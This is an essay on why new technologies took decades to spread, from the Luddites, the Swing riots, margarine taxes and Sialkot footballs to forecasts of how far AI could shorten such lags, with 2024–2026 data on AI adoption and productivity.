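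Parente and Prescott (1999) estimate in *Monopoly rights* that poor countries today could roughly triple their output, without any more labour or capital, by ending monopoly rights in every industry. In their model, the suppliers of an input, such as a group of workers, have the sole right to supply every firm that uses a particular production process. According to the abstract of an earlier version, other studies had put the cost of monopoly at no more than a few per cent of output. The new estimate is much higher because the protected group not only raises its price but also causes industries to use inferior technology, and to use it inefficiently.

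The threefold gain comes from the model, not from measurements of any country, but a real case also suggests that restrictive work practices hold back productivity. According to a VoxEU column, productivity in American iron-ore mining rose rapidly after competition from Brazil led unions to concede changes in work practices. Productivity growth had been poor in the 1970s and early 1980s, so the restrictive practices may have delayed these gains by a decade or more.

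### The Luddites and the Swing riots

English spinners, wool combers and shearers all challenged new machines through the law, and Parliament ruled against each group. The Luddites of 1811–13 then turned to violence and broke machines. In Nottinghamshire they were mostly stocking knitters, who objected to low pay and shoddy goods more than to the knitting frame itself, which was over 200 years old. In Yorkshire they were croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand and feared being replaced by shearing frames.

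Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent thousands of troops, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813. The croppers gained little time. According to contemporary figures reported by the historian E. P. Thompson, the number of pairs of shears worked by machine in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817.

Farm labourers may have had more success in resisting machinery. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine, which separates grain from chaff, in 1786. Farmers adopted it slowly until about 1810 because early models were expensive and unreliable. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as by hand. Threshing had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and in August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines. The unrest, known as the Swing riots, spread to 45 counties, and rioters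 attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of the year. Army units restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which were later commuted.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the Swing riots of the early 1830s. The study covered 9,674 parishes and used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys published before the riots to identify which had machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent of those without. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so the study also used differences in soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on Britain's heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, although they had not been more violent before 1830.

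By this second method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, up from fewer than 0.4 in the simple comparison. Much of this difference probably arises because many machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but Caprettini and Voth found advertisements for machines in only 36 of these. If the advertisements covered about one machine in nine everywhere, 6.5 riots for each recorded machine would mean about 0.7 for each actual one. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong near manufacturing towns, where labourers could find other work.

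The 2017 working paper *Rage Against the Machines* reports in its abstract that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas with riots. This claim needs caution because it does not appear in the published 2020 article of the same name, which does not estimate how the riots affected later use of the machines.

Threats could have slowed the adoption of farm machines, however. Isolated barns were harder to guard than mills, and some magistrates advised farmers to give up the machines. Farmers also paid local taxes to support the unemployed, so replacing labourers with a machine saved them less than it saved a mill owner. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many labourers to support that he had them dig his land with spades instead of ploughing it. Surplus labour could have slowed adoption even without further threats if it kept wages low in the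 same areas.

### Laws against cars and margarine

Laws can restrict a technology across a whole country. Britain's Locomotive Acts, the usual example, limited vehicles on public roads to walking pace.

| Year | Main rules |
|---|---|
| 1861 | Speed limits of 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns |
| 1865 | Limits of 4 and 2 mph; a crew of three, one of whom walks at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag |
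| 1878 | The national flag rule ends; someone must still walk 20 yards ahead |
| 1896 | Vehicles under three tons are exempt and may travel at up to 14 mph, which officials lower to 12 |
| 1903 | Speed limit of 20 mph for cars |

Parliament wrote the early rules for steam traction engines, which weighed many tons, damaged roads and frightened horses. The rules later applied to petrol cars only because the cars fitted the legal definition of a locomotive.

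These laws probably delayed British car making by only five or six years, though popular histories often blame them for the industry's late start. French firms began to sell petrol cars in about 1890, and British production began soon after the 1896 Act. Cars were still a luxury at the time, and even in the United States sales took off only in 1909. By 1913 Britain was making about 34,000 vehicles a year and France about 45,000. The historian S. B. Saul attributed much of the British industry's weakness before 1914 to engineers who cared more about a car's design than about producing it cheaply.

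The Acts may have done more harm to steam vehicles. Inventors had run steam carriages on English roads in the 1830s, when turnpike trusts charged them very high tolls. The Acts' low speed limits later gave engineers little reason to develop a light steam carriage in the twenty years before the petrol car, though nobody can say whether one would have succeeded.

Margarine faced legal obstacles for longer. Calestous Juma, a scholar of innovation policy, discusses it in his 2016 book *Innovation and Its Enemies*, which argues that people resist new products more because they expect to lose by them than because the products are new. The French chemist Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès invented margarine in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter. American dairy farmers complained, sometimes correctly, that dealers were passing it off as butter. In 1886 Congress taxed margarine at 2 cents a pound and required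 makers and sellers to buy expensive licences. In 1902 it raised the tax to 10 cents for margarine coloured yellow and cut it to a quarter of a cent for white margarine. Many states banned yellow margarine altogether.

The federal tax on yellow margarine was forty times the tax on white margarine. Clear labels would have been enough to prevent fraud, but the higher tax protected butter from competition because customers disliked white margarine. Manufacturers responded by supplying a capsule of dye for customers to knead in at home. Congress repealed the federal tax in 1950, and by the late 1950s Americans were eating more margarine than butter. Wisconsin, a dairy state, kept its ban on yellow margarine until 1967.

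Eighty-one years passed between the invention and the repeal, but the tax did not cause all of that delay. Early margarine contained beef fat, and manufacturers could not make the modern product until a process for hardening vegetable oils appeared in the early twentieth century. Butter shortages during the Second World War also led many families to try margarine. The laws did not stop its sale, but they probably kept many poorer Americans from buying a cheaper food for decades.

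### Resistance inside the firm

Workers can also block a technology without a law, a union or a riot. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) reports an example that the researchers found by accident in Sialkot, Pakistan, where more than 100 firms make about 30 million footballs a year. Workers cut the hexagonal and pentagonal panels of a standard ball from sheets of artificial leather by pressing a metal die through them. The researchers designed a die that fitted the pentagons together more tightly, so that a sheet yielded about 272 pentagons instead of about 250.

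The new die lowered a typical firm's costs by about 1 per cent, in an industry with profit margins of about 8 per cent. In May 2012 the researchers gave it to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed their cutters how to use it. They expected to study how the die spread from these firms to others. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls.

When the researchers asked 18 of the firms why they had not adopted the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to use it. Ignorance could not explain the firms' choice, and neither could cost, since the die was free and the median firm would have recovered the other expenses of adopting it in 22 days.

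Over 90 per cent of the firms paid cutters by the piece, with no reward for saving material, and the new die slowed the cutters down, at least at first. If pentagons take a third of a cutter's time and the new die doubles that time, each ball takes a third longer to cut and the cutter's hourly earnings fall by a quarter. Compensating the cutters in full would have added only about 0.15 per cent to the typical firm's costs, far less than the firm saved on material. But few owners changed how they paid cutters, and some cutters told owners that the die did not work well.

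In September 2013 the researchers randomly divided the 31 of these firms still in business into two groups. They reminded both groups about the die. At each firm in one group, they also explained the problem with piece rates to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's pay for showing the owner that they could use the new die. Five of the 13 firms in this group that had not yet adopted the die did so within six months, compared with none of the 13 in the other group. If the offer had made no difference, there would have been only about a 2 per cent chance of all five adopters being in the group that received it.

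The bonuses came to $270 a firm, less than the median firm would save in a month. Atkin and colleagues conclude that a conflict of interest inside firms had kept them from using the die. Their main evidence is that such a small payment to employees changed what firms did, though the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the payment from that of the explanation owners received with it. Eight of the 13 firms still did not adopt the die, so other obstacles probably remained.

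These cutters opposed the die because of how their employers paid them, not because they feared for their jobs, since the die needed slightly more of their labour. Their opposition succeeded because owners relied on them to judge whether the die worked. So when an owner seems to lack information, the real problem may be that the people who have it would lose by sharing it. The experiment followed the firms for only a couple of years, so it does not show how long such resistance can last.

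### Whether resistance changed the date or only the place

Local resistance often moved a technology elsewhere. In the eighteenth century, workers in the West of England fought machines for preparing wool for spinning and for finishing cloth. Their region lost its lead in woollen cloth to the West Riding of Yorkshire, which had no organised guilds to oppose the machines. In the West of England, opposition to one of the wool-preparing machines ended in 1795, during a trade boom. The region suffered a serious loss, but the delay for Britain was much smaller because the machines were used in Yorkshire.

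Opponents could delay a technology across a country if they controlled the national market or if most people shared their view. The rulers of Tokugawa Japan, which had little contact with other countries, eliminated muskets. In England, many Protestants distrusted quinine, an effective treatment for malaria, because Jesuits had promoted it. Oliver Cromwell refused to take it and died of a malarial fever. Mokyr estimates that this prejudice delayed full acceptance of the drug by half a century.

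Outside cases like these, resistance seems to have delayed economic impact by years more often than decades. It also cannot explain the longest lags described in earlier sections. Waterwheel owners put up relatively little organised opposition to steam, yet steam took about 80 years after Watt's patent to have its main effect on British productivity.

Some of the delay was beneficial. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, most of them in countries that had allowed its sale. Asbestos spread through buildings and factories for decades before most governments restricted it, and earlier resistance would have saved many lives. Light testing was easier to justify for wartime penicillin, which doctors gave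 to patients who might otherwise have died, than for thalidomide, which many people took only to sleep better.

Estimates of the average lag cover only technologies that eventually spread, so they leave out those that opponents stopped for good. Historians cannot simply add these, because they do not know which abandoned technologies would have worked. Mokyr, for example, asks whether airships would have become fast and safe if the aviation industry had not switched to aeroplanes between the wars, and calls the answer the outcome of "an experiment never performed".

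## Which delays came from missing knowledge and which did not

Determined opponents can delay a technology even when everyone understands it well, so more research would do little to shorten those delays. It is harder to say how much research would have helped with the other causes. The first section divided causes into informational, physical and social ones, but the informational category includes both what a chemist could have learned in a library and what Bosch learned when his steel tubes burst. Faster thinking would save much more time in the library than in experiments like Bosch's, so it helps to separate thought from experiments, and construction from biological time.

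### Five kinds of delay

People could have ended some delays just by thinking. Chemists could probably have purified penicillin years before the Oxford team did if any of them had thought it worth trying. The tractor that could weed between rows of corn needed no new science.

Some of the missing knowledge could only have come from experiments. Mittasch's team had to test thousands of catalysts for ammonia synthesis, and no theory would have led the Peoria laboratory to the high-yielding penicillin mould it found on a cantaloupe.

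Some delays lasted until people had built infrastructure such as a power grid or a container port, or until old equipment was no longer worth keeping. Others depended on biology or the seasons. Borlaug, for example, had to wait for each generation of wheat to ripen. Some lasted until dockworkers, regulators or rival firms consented.

The delay from tacit skill was partly biological time and partly time spent on experiments. A Lowell weaver needed about nine months to approach full output on three looms, because people learn a manual skill only by practising it, although better teaching might have shortened that time. The industry also spent decades working out how to run a mill through a long series of experiments.

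Choosing a standard container required both engineering and agreement among companies. Engineers could have worked out a reasonable size fairly quickly, since several sizes would have worked. Getting companies to give up boxes they had already bought took longer, and the New York Central Railroad preferred a design that its rival could not carry.

The table below has a separate column for wars, slumps, low wages and lack of demand, which fit none of the five kinds but caused too much delay to leave out.

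### Dividing up the years

The dates in the table come from earlier sections, but how the years are divided among the causes is a judgement, because nobody has measured it. Where two causes operated at once, those years count toward the one that seems to have been harder to remove. For the longest delays, moving five or ten years from one column to another would be just as easy to defend.

| Case | Total years | Thought | Experiments | Building and wear | Biological time | Consent | Prices, demand and war |
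|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power in Britain, 1769 to about 1850 | 80 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power looms, 1788–1842 | 54 | 5 | 25 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Factory electricity, 1883 to early 1920s | 40 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Tractors, 1892–1940 | 48 | 8 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Synthetic ammonia, 1909–50 | 41 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Penicillin, 1928–44 | 16 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
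| Short-stemmed wheat, Japan to India, 1935–66 | 31 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Computers, about 1949–95 | 46 | 6 | 20 | 17 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Container shipping, 1956–71 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Just under half of the 371 years were spent on thought and experiments, mostly on experiments. Thought alone could have saved about 50 years, or 13 per cent. Waiting for consent took only 21 years, more than a third of them in container shipping. That figure is probably too low for technology in general, because all nine technologies in the table eventually succeeded, and it leaves out any that opponents stopped for good.

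### The speed-up formula

Suppose that faster research speeds up a share f of a delay by s times, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole delay then becomes shorter by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it speeds up.

With f = 0.6 and s = 10, a 40-year lag falls to about 18 years, because the 24 years that research can speed up shrink to 2.4 and the other 16 stay the same. Even if the research took no time, the lag would be 16 years. Doubling s to 20 would save only another 1.2 years, but raising f from 0.6 to 0.8 would save about seven. The share of the delay that faster research can affect therefore matters more than how fast the research becomes.

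If thinking and experiments had both been ten times as fast, penicillin's delay would have fallen from 16 years to 3.4, and factory electricity's from 40 years to 26.5. Ammonia would still have taken almost 36 years, and containers 13 years.

Assuming that AI would speed up thought and experiments equally is optimistic, because a catalyst test takes the same time whoever designs it. When stages speed up by different amounts, the new lag is each stage's length divided by its own speed-up, added across all stages. If thought became 100 times as fast but experiments only three times as fast, steam's 80-year lag would fall to 43 years, compared with 35 years if both became ten times as fast.

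### Where the formula fails

The formula adds up the stages as if each began when the last one ended, but they often overlap. If engineers spend six years developing a crane while a union spends the same six years negotiating, the lag is six years, and faster engineering alone would not shorten it. Firms can also shorten a lag by overlapping stages on purpose, as when they manufactured Covid-19 vaccines before the trials had finished.

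Better designs may require less construction. Single-train ammonia plants replaced several production lines with one, and separate motors let manufacturers build lighter factories. In such cases research shortens the construction stage even if builders work no faster, so f is larger than it first appears.

When one stage of development speeds up, a slower stage after it can become the bottleneck. Penicillin stayed scarce even after its laboratory yield rose tenfold, because engineers had not yet made deep-tank fermentation work. Many inventions arriving together could also create a queue. If hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and researchers send them 1,000 at once, testing them all will take ten years.

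Faster improvement also gives buyers more reason to wait for a better or cheaper machine, so AI could lengthen this part of the delay even while shortening the research.

### Amodei's case for compression

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects great compression despite limits like these. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines AI systems that are more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work 10 to 100 times as fast as people and run as millions of copies. He then considers what would hold them back, much as an air force with plenty of pilots can run short of planes. He names five limits:

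- the speed of the outside world, including cells, animals and hardware
- a lack of data
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict
- human constraints, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Some of these limits may weaken with time. An AI system might, for example, develop a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment.

Amodei guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He believes that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in the field. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because the same few researchers tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Most of these discoveries also don't depend on each other, so many teams could work in parallel. He doubts that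 AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because research takes several rounds of experiments, and each round takes time.

He also argues that many discoveries came later than they could have, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, which was developed some 25 years after scientists first noticed the bacterial system it uses. The decade-long delay in developing penicillin supports his argument, but CRISPR is a weaker example. Scientists saw the system's repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s but did not show until 2007 that they help bacteria resist viruses, so part of the 25-year delay came from the need for experiments.

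Amodei is forecasting the rate of discovery, not how long each invention waits. Ten times as many teams working in parallel could make ten times as many discoveries, even if each one took as long as before to reach patients. The table would be evidence against a forecast that each wait will shrink tenfold, because that requires f to be at least 0.9, even if the faster stages take no time. Penicillin comes closest, with 14 of its 16 years in thought and experiments, and even there faster research could shorten the wait at most eightfold.

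Amodei suggests that the wait for a drug that works very well could be about a year from start to finish. In his view, trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Wartime penicillin fits this argument, but a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease or slow ageing fits it less well, because its benefit might take many years to appear even if it were large. Amodei accepts that long-term studies can take decades and hopes that better biological markers will shorten them.

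He is less confident about economic growth than about invention, because human constraints affect growth more. His company would profit from the future he describes, and he mentions the risk that such essays will look like propaganda.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities continue to improve quickly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the four steps they describe. Researchers invent a method, developers turn it into products, people and firms choose to use them, and organisations, laws and norms then adapt. Each step has its own speed limit. When Narayanan presented the essay at a World Bank conference, he used the electrification of factories as a historical analogy for the last step.

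Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, writing that "diffusion barriers won't be overcome through capability improvement". Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or another outside constraint continues to slow the rest. They repeated the argument in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026).

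The table supports their expectation of long delays better than it supports their emphasis on organisations and institutions. Building and wear account for more than four times as many years of delay as consent does. Even in factory electrification, their own example, expensive power and old plant seem to have caused more of the delay than slow reorganisation did.

Improvements in technology have also ended some delays that seemed to have social causes. Corn Belt farmers bought tractors once the machines could weed corn, though some historians thought a lack of credit had held them back. Societies may also have become quicker at using inventions. According to an article in the IMF's magazine (2025), information technology raised productivity faster than steam did because society had learned to make better use of new technology.

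Two points favour Narayanan and Kapoor. Container shipping, where consent took more than half of the time, fits their account well. Consent may also take longer now than in most of these cases. Penicillin has no years in the consent column, but regulators would require far more evidence for a new antibiotic today. However, Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their 2025 restatement that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

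### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

People did the redesign, training and construction in all the historical cases, but sufficiently capable AI might do this work itself. An AI system that invented a new process could also plan the factory, write its control software, train the staff and direct construction robots. In the formula, this would raise f as well as s. *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reply to Amodei on the LessWrong forum, makes a similar argument and expresses doubt that anyone can be confident his bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

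This argument is most convincing for training. Every new weaver at Lowell had to practise for months, but once one AI system learned to run a machine, its developers could copy it to every factory with suitable equipment. The copies would still need some adjustment because factories differ.

AI could also lead owners to replace old factories sooner. In the earlier example, the owner kept a steam-powered mill that cost $100,000 a year because a new electric one would have cost $105,000, including $20,000 in interest and wear. If AI and robots halved the construction cost, interest and wear would fall to $10,000, the new mill would cost $95,000 a year, and the owner should replace the old one immediately. The years in the building column therefore depend partly on construction costs and could fall. However, someone would first have to build the robots and the factories that make them, largely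 at today's speed.

Delays caused by people withholding consent would be harder to shorten than those caused by missing knowledge. An AI adviser might have told the football makers of Sialkot that their piece rates gave cutters a reason to reject the new die, and suggested a bonus. But it could also have helped the New York Central keep its customers' freight away from its rival. AI can find bargains that leave everyone better off, but people still have to accept them, and in some disputes no such bargain exists.

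AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If AI could handle its own adoption, a 69-year gap would make little sense. The respondents may have rejected that idea or may not have compared their two answers. Changing the wording of a question moved the dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stayed the same, so the survey is weak evidence either way.

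### Models in which the slowest task limits growth

Economists have applied the same reasoning to whole economies. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desktop computer is now about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

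A simple model shows why. Suppose that output depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another:

output = 1 / (a₁/x₁ + a₂/x₂ + …)

Each x is the amount of a task that gets done, starting at 1, and each a is that task's initial share of total cost. If AI multiplies the amount done by s for a share f of the tasks, output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s), as in the speed-up formula. The table shows the most that output could rise if AI did some tasks in unlimited quantity.

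| Share of tasks that AI does without limit | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the gain comes at the end, when few slow tasks remain. Jones also concludes from his own work that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fitted a fuller model of this kind to American data. They found that, within individual tasks, machines' productivity had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation therefore raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines, and it accounts for about half of past growth, according to the summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

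Their forecasts vary widely with the scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites results from the paper in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts at least 30 per cent instead, mainly because its author thinks automation will come sooner. Even with weak links, then, the speed of growth depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks, and data on past automation are a limited guide to this.

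Other models differ on whether the last tasks will ever be automated. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks, so explosive growth seems hard to avoid if full automation is possible. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode even with bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), by contrast, a single essential physical task that machines can never do keeps human labour necessary, even with unlimited computing power.

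The historical cases support the general idea of weak links, because ammonia and containers would have arrived only slightly sooner with much faster research. But people could sometimes work around a weak link, as shippers did by using Felixstowe while Tilbury's dockers refused containers. A model that assumes every task is essential leaves out such workarounds and can exaggerate the delay.

These models also forecast the growth of a whole economy, not how long a particular invention takes to come into wide use. An effective new antibiotic could reach most hospitals within a few years and still have almost no effect on GDP, because treating infections is a small part of the economy.

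## Evidence from AI's own spread and from early AI-generated inventions

AI has been in wide use long enough to provide some data, mostly on how fast people and firms are adopting it. Much less is known about how fast the things people invent with AI reach their users. Fast adoption of AI does not imply that these inventions will spread as fast, because people can use a chatbot on phones and computers they already own, while a new catalyst needs a factory.

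### Who uses AI, and for how much of their work

In the second quarter of 2026, 61.8 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*). The companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), counts employed adults who answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", however little they use it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives stricter measures from the same survey.

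| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it for any purpose | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Nearly half of workers therefore use generative AI, but for only about one working hour in sixteen. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), by the same research team, reports a survey that asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their occupation's main tasks they did with AI. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks were done with AI by a majority of the people who did them.

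How much people use AI also differs from how much it seems able to do. A common measure of exposure to AI predicted that 61 per cent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8 per cent did, probably because of privacy rules and the consequences of errors. Workers who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did. That suggests people need time to learn what it is good for, although keen users would also have started earlier.

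Surveys of firms give lower figures. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7 per cent of firms with employees used AI in September 2023 and 10 per cent in October 2025. The share rose to 17 per cent in November 2025, mainly because the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the new definition, the share was about 22 per cent in July 2026 and 24 per cent in October. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32 per cent of workers, because large firms were more likely to use it.

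Other surveys report much higher use by firms. Baily and colleagues compare the Census figure of about 17 per cent in March 2026 with 88 per cent in a McKinsey survey from November 2025. They attribute much of the gap to McKinsey's unrepresentative sample, which contains many large corporations. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that 86 per cent of small businesses that had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. These differences resemble the gap between a technology's arrival and the intensity of its use in the cross-country studies.

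### AI on the same clock as earlier technologies

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) compare AI with electricity, computing and the internet by counting years from each technology's first usable product. They date electricity from the Niagara transmission line of 1896, computing from the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, and the internet from its commercial opening in 1995. For AI, they use GPT-2, a language model from February 2019.

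By this measure, generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet and much faster than computers. After about seven years, 45 per cent of American workers were using it. The internet reached 42 per cent after six years, and computers took 16 years to reach 46 per cent. Electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power after eight years.

The comparison depends on the choice of GPT-2, which few people ever used for their jobs. Esposito and Zhang also date the breakthrough behind each technology and the product that made it a mass standard. The table uses their dates to show how long each technology took to reach about 45 per cent of workers.

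| Clock starts with | Computers (46% in 1993) | Generative AI (45% in mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough: the microprocessor, 1971; the image-recognition program AlexNet, 2012 | 22 years | 13.5 years |
| First usable product: personal computers, 1977; GPT-2, 2019 | 16 years | 7 years |
| Mass standard: the IBM PC, 1981; ChatGPT, 2022 | 12 years | 3.5 years |

AI spread faster than computing whichever start date is used, but the estimates range from less than twice as fast to more than three times as fast. Anyone who dates computing from the electronic machines of the 1940s would also have to date AI from the first artificial neural networks of the 1950s, which would make both lags very long.

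Anthropic (2025), which sells AI, attributes the fast adoption to the technology's usefulness, existing digital infrastructure and how little training people need to start using it. The existing infrastructure probably made the largest difference. Users of electricity had to wait for power lines and then often for a new factory, whereas users of AI already had the computers and internet connections they needed. AI companies still had to build data centres, and Esposito and Zhang report that private investment in AI in the United States rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025. But customers could start using AI as soon as they opened an account.

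AI's adoption therefore shows how fast a technology can spread when most of its complements are already in place, but it is a poor guide to how fast inventions that need new complements will spread.

### Losses in factories that adopted AI early

Manufacturers used AI before chatbots existed, for example to spot defects in photographs of finished products. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found from a compulsory survey of about 28,500 American plants that 22.8 per cent used some AI in 2021.

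Their companion paper, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), combines surveys of plants for 2017 and 2021 with official records of how those plants performed. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A plant one standard deviation higher on the researchers' index of AI use had 1.33 per cent lower TFP than an otherwise similar plant.

Plants might have adopted AI because they were already in trouble, so McElheran and colleagues used the fact that some plants had not adopted AI because they lacked people with AI skills. They estimate that AI lowered TFP by about 44 per cent among plants whose decision depended on having such skills. They don't regard this as typical, since digitally advanced firms would have adopted AI anyway and probably lost much less. The estimate also assumes that a shortage of AI skills affects productivity only by discouraging the use of AI, which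 is hard to check.

The losses seem to have been real and not just the result of uncounted investment, the other explanation for the J-curve. Plants that used AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as lean manufacturing.

Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, each standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2 per cent more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. If AI helped put some plants out of business, looking only at survivors overstates the recovery. McElheran and colleagues also could not tell when the gains overtook the losses, because they did not know the year in which each plant adopted AI and their data end in 2022. Their results are still preliminary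 and provide little evidence about generative AI, which most firms adopted later. They do show that adopting AI can mean years of disruption when it has to fit into a physical production process.

### Whether national productivity has started to rise

Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the J-curve model and co-wrote both manufacturing papers, wrote in the Financial Times in February 2026 that the gains had begun to show. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. The government had just cut its count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while output was still growing well, so output per worker must have risen faster than it had seemed. Brynjolfsson called this a move into a "harvest phase", but added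 that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm the trend.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, had doubted that AI was visible in national figures but changed his mind in March 2026 after similar revisions. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that spending on AI infrastructure could explain the growth in output even if AI was not making anyone more productive. It also notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

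Later data weakened his claim. By November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth at 3.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025, according to Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, so productivity grew more slowly in the year Brynjolfsson singled out than in the year before. Quarterly figures are even less reliable. Quartz (2026) reported that the Bureau first estimated growth in early 2026 at an annual rate of 0.8 per cent, then cut the estimate to 0.3 per cent.

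The average over several years is more useful. Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). AI cannot have caused all of the faster growth, because the period begins almost three years before ChatGPT was released.

CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers a different explanation. In 2020 and 2021 many firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to recover. When they later let the number fall, output per hour rose without any new technology. After 2022, growth in hours worked slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus labour. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted in which industries growth in hours slowed or productivity grew faster. Adjusted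 for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment, TFP grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026.

This is good evidence against a large effect of AI by 2024, the last year with detailed industry data. It is weaker evidence about 2026, when workers were using AI for 50 per cent more hours than in 2024. Productivity growth from a release of surplus labour should also end eventually, but productivity still grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

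The surveys allow a rough estimate of how much AI could have added to productivity growth. Suppose that generative AI saved no time before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that by mid-2026 it was saving the 2.2 per cent of work hours that workers report. If workers had turned all of that time into extra output, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year.

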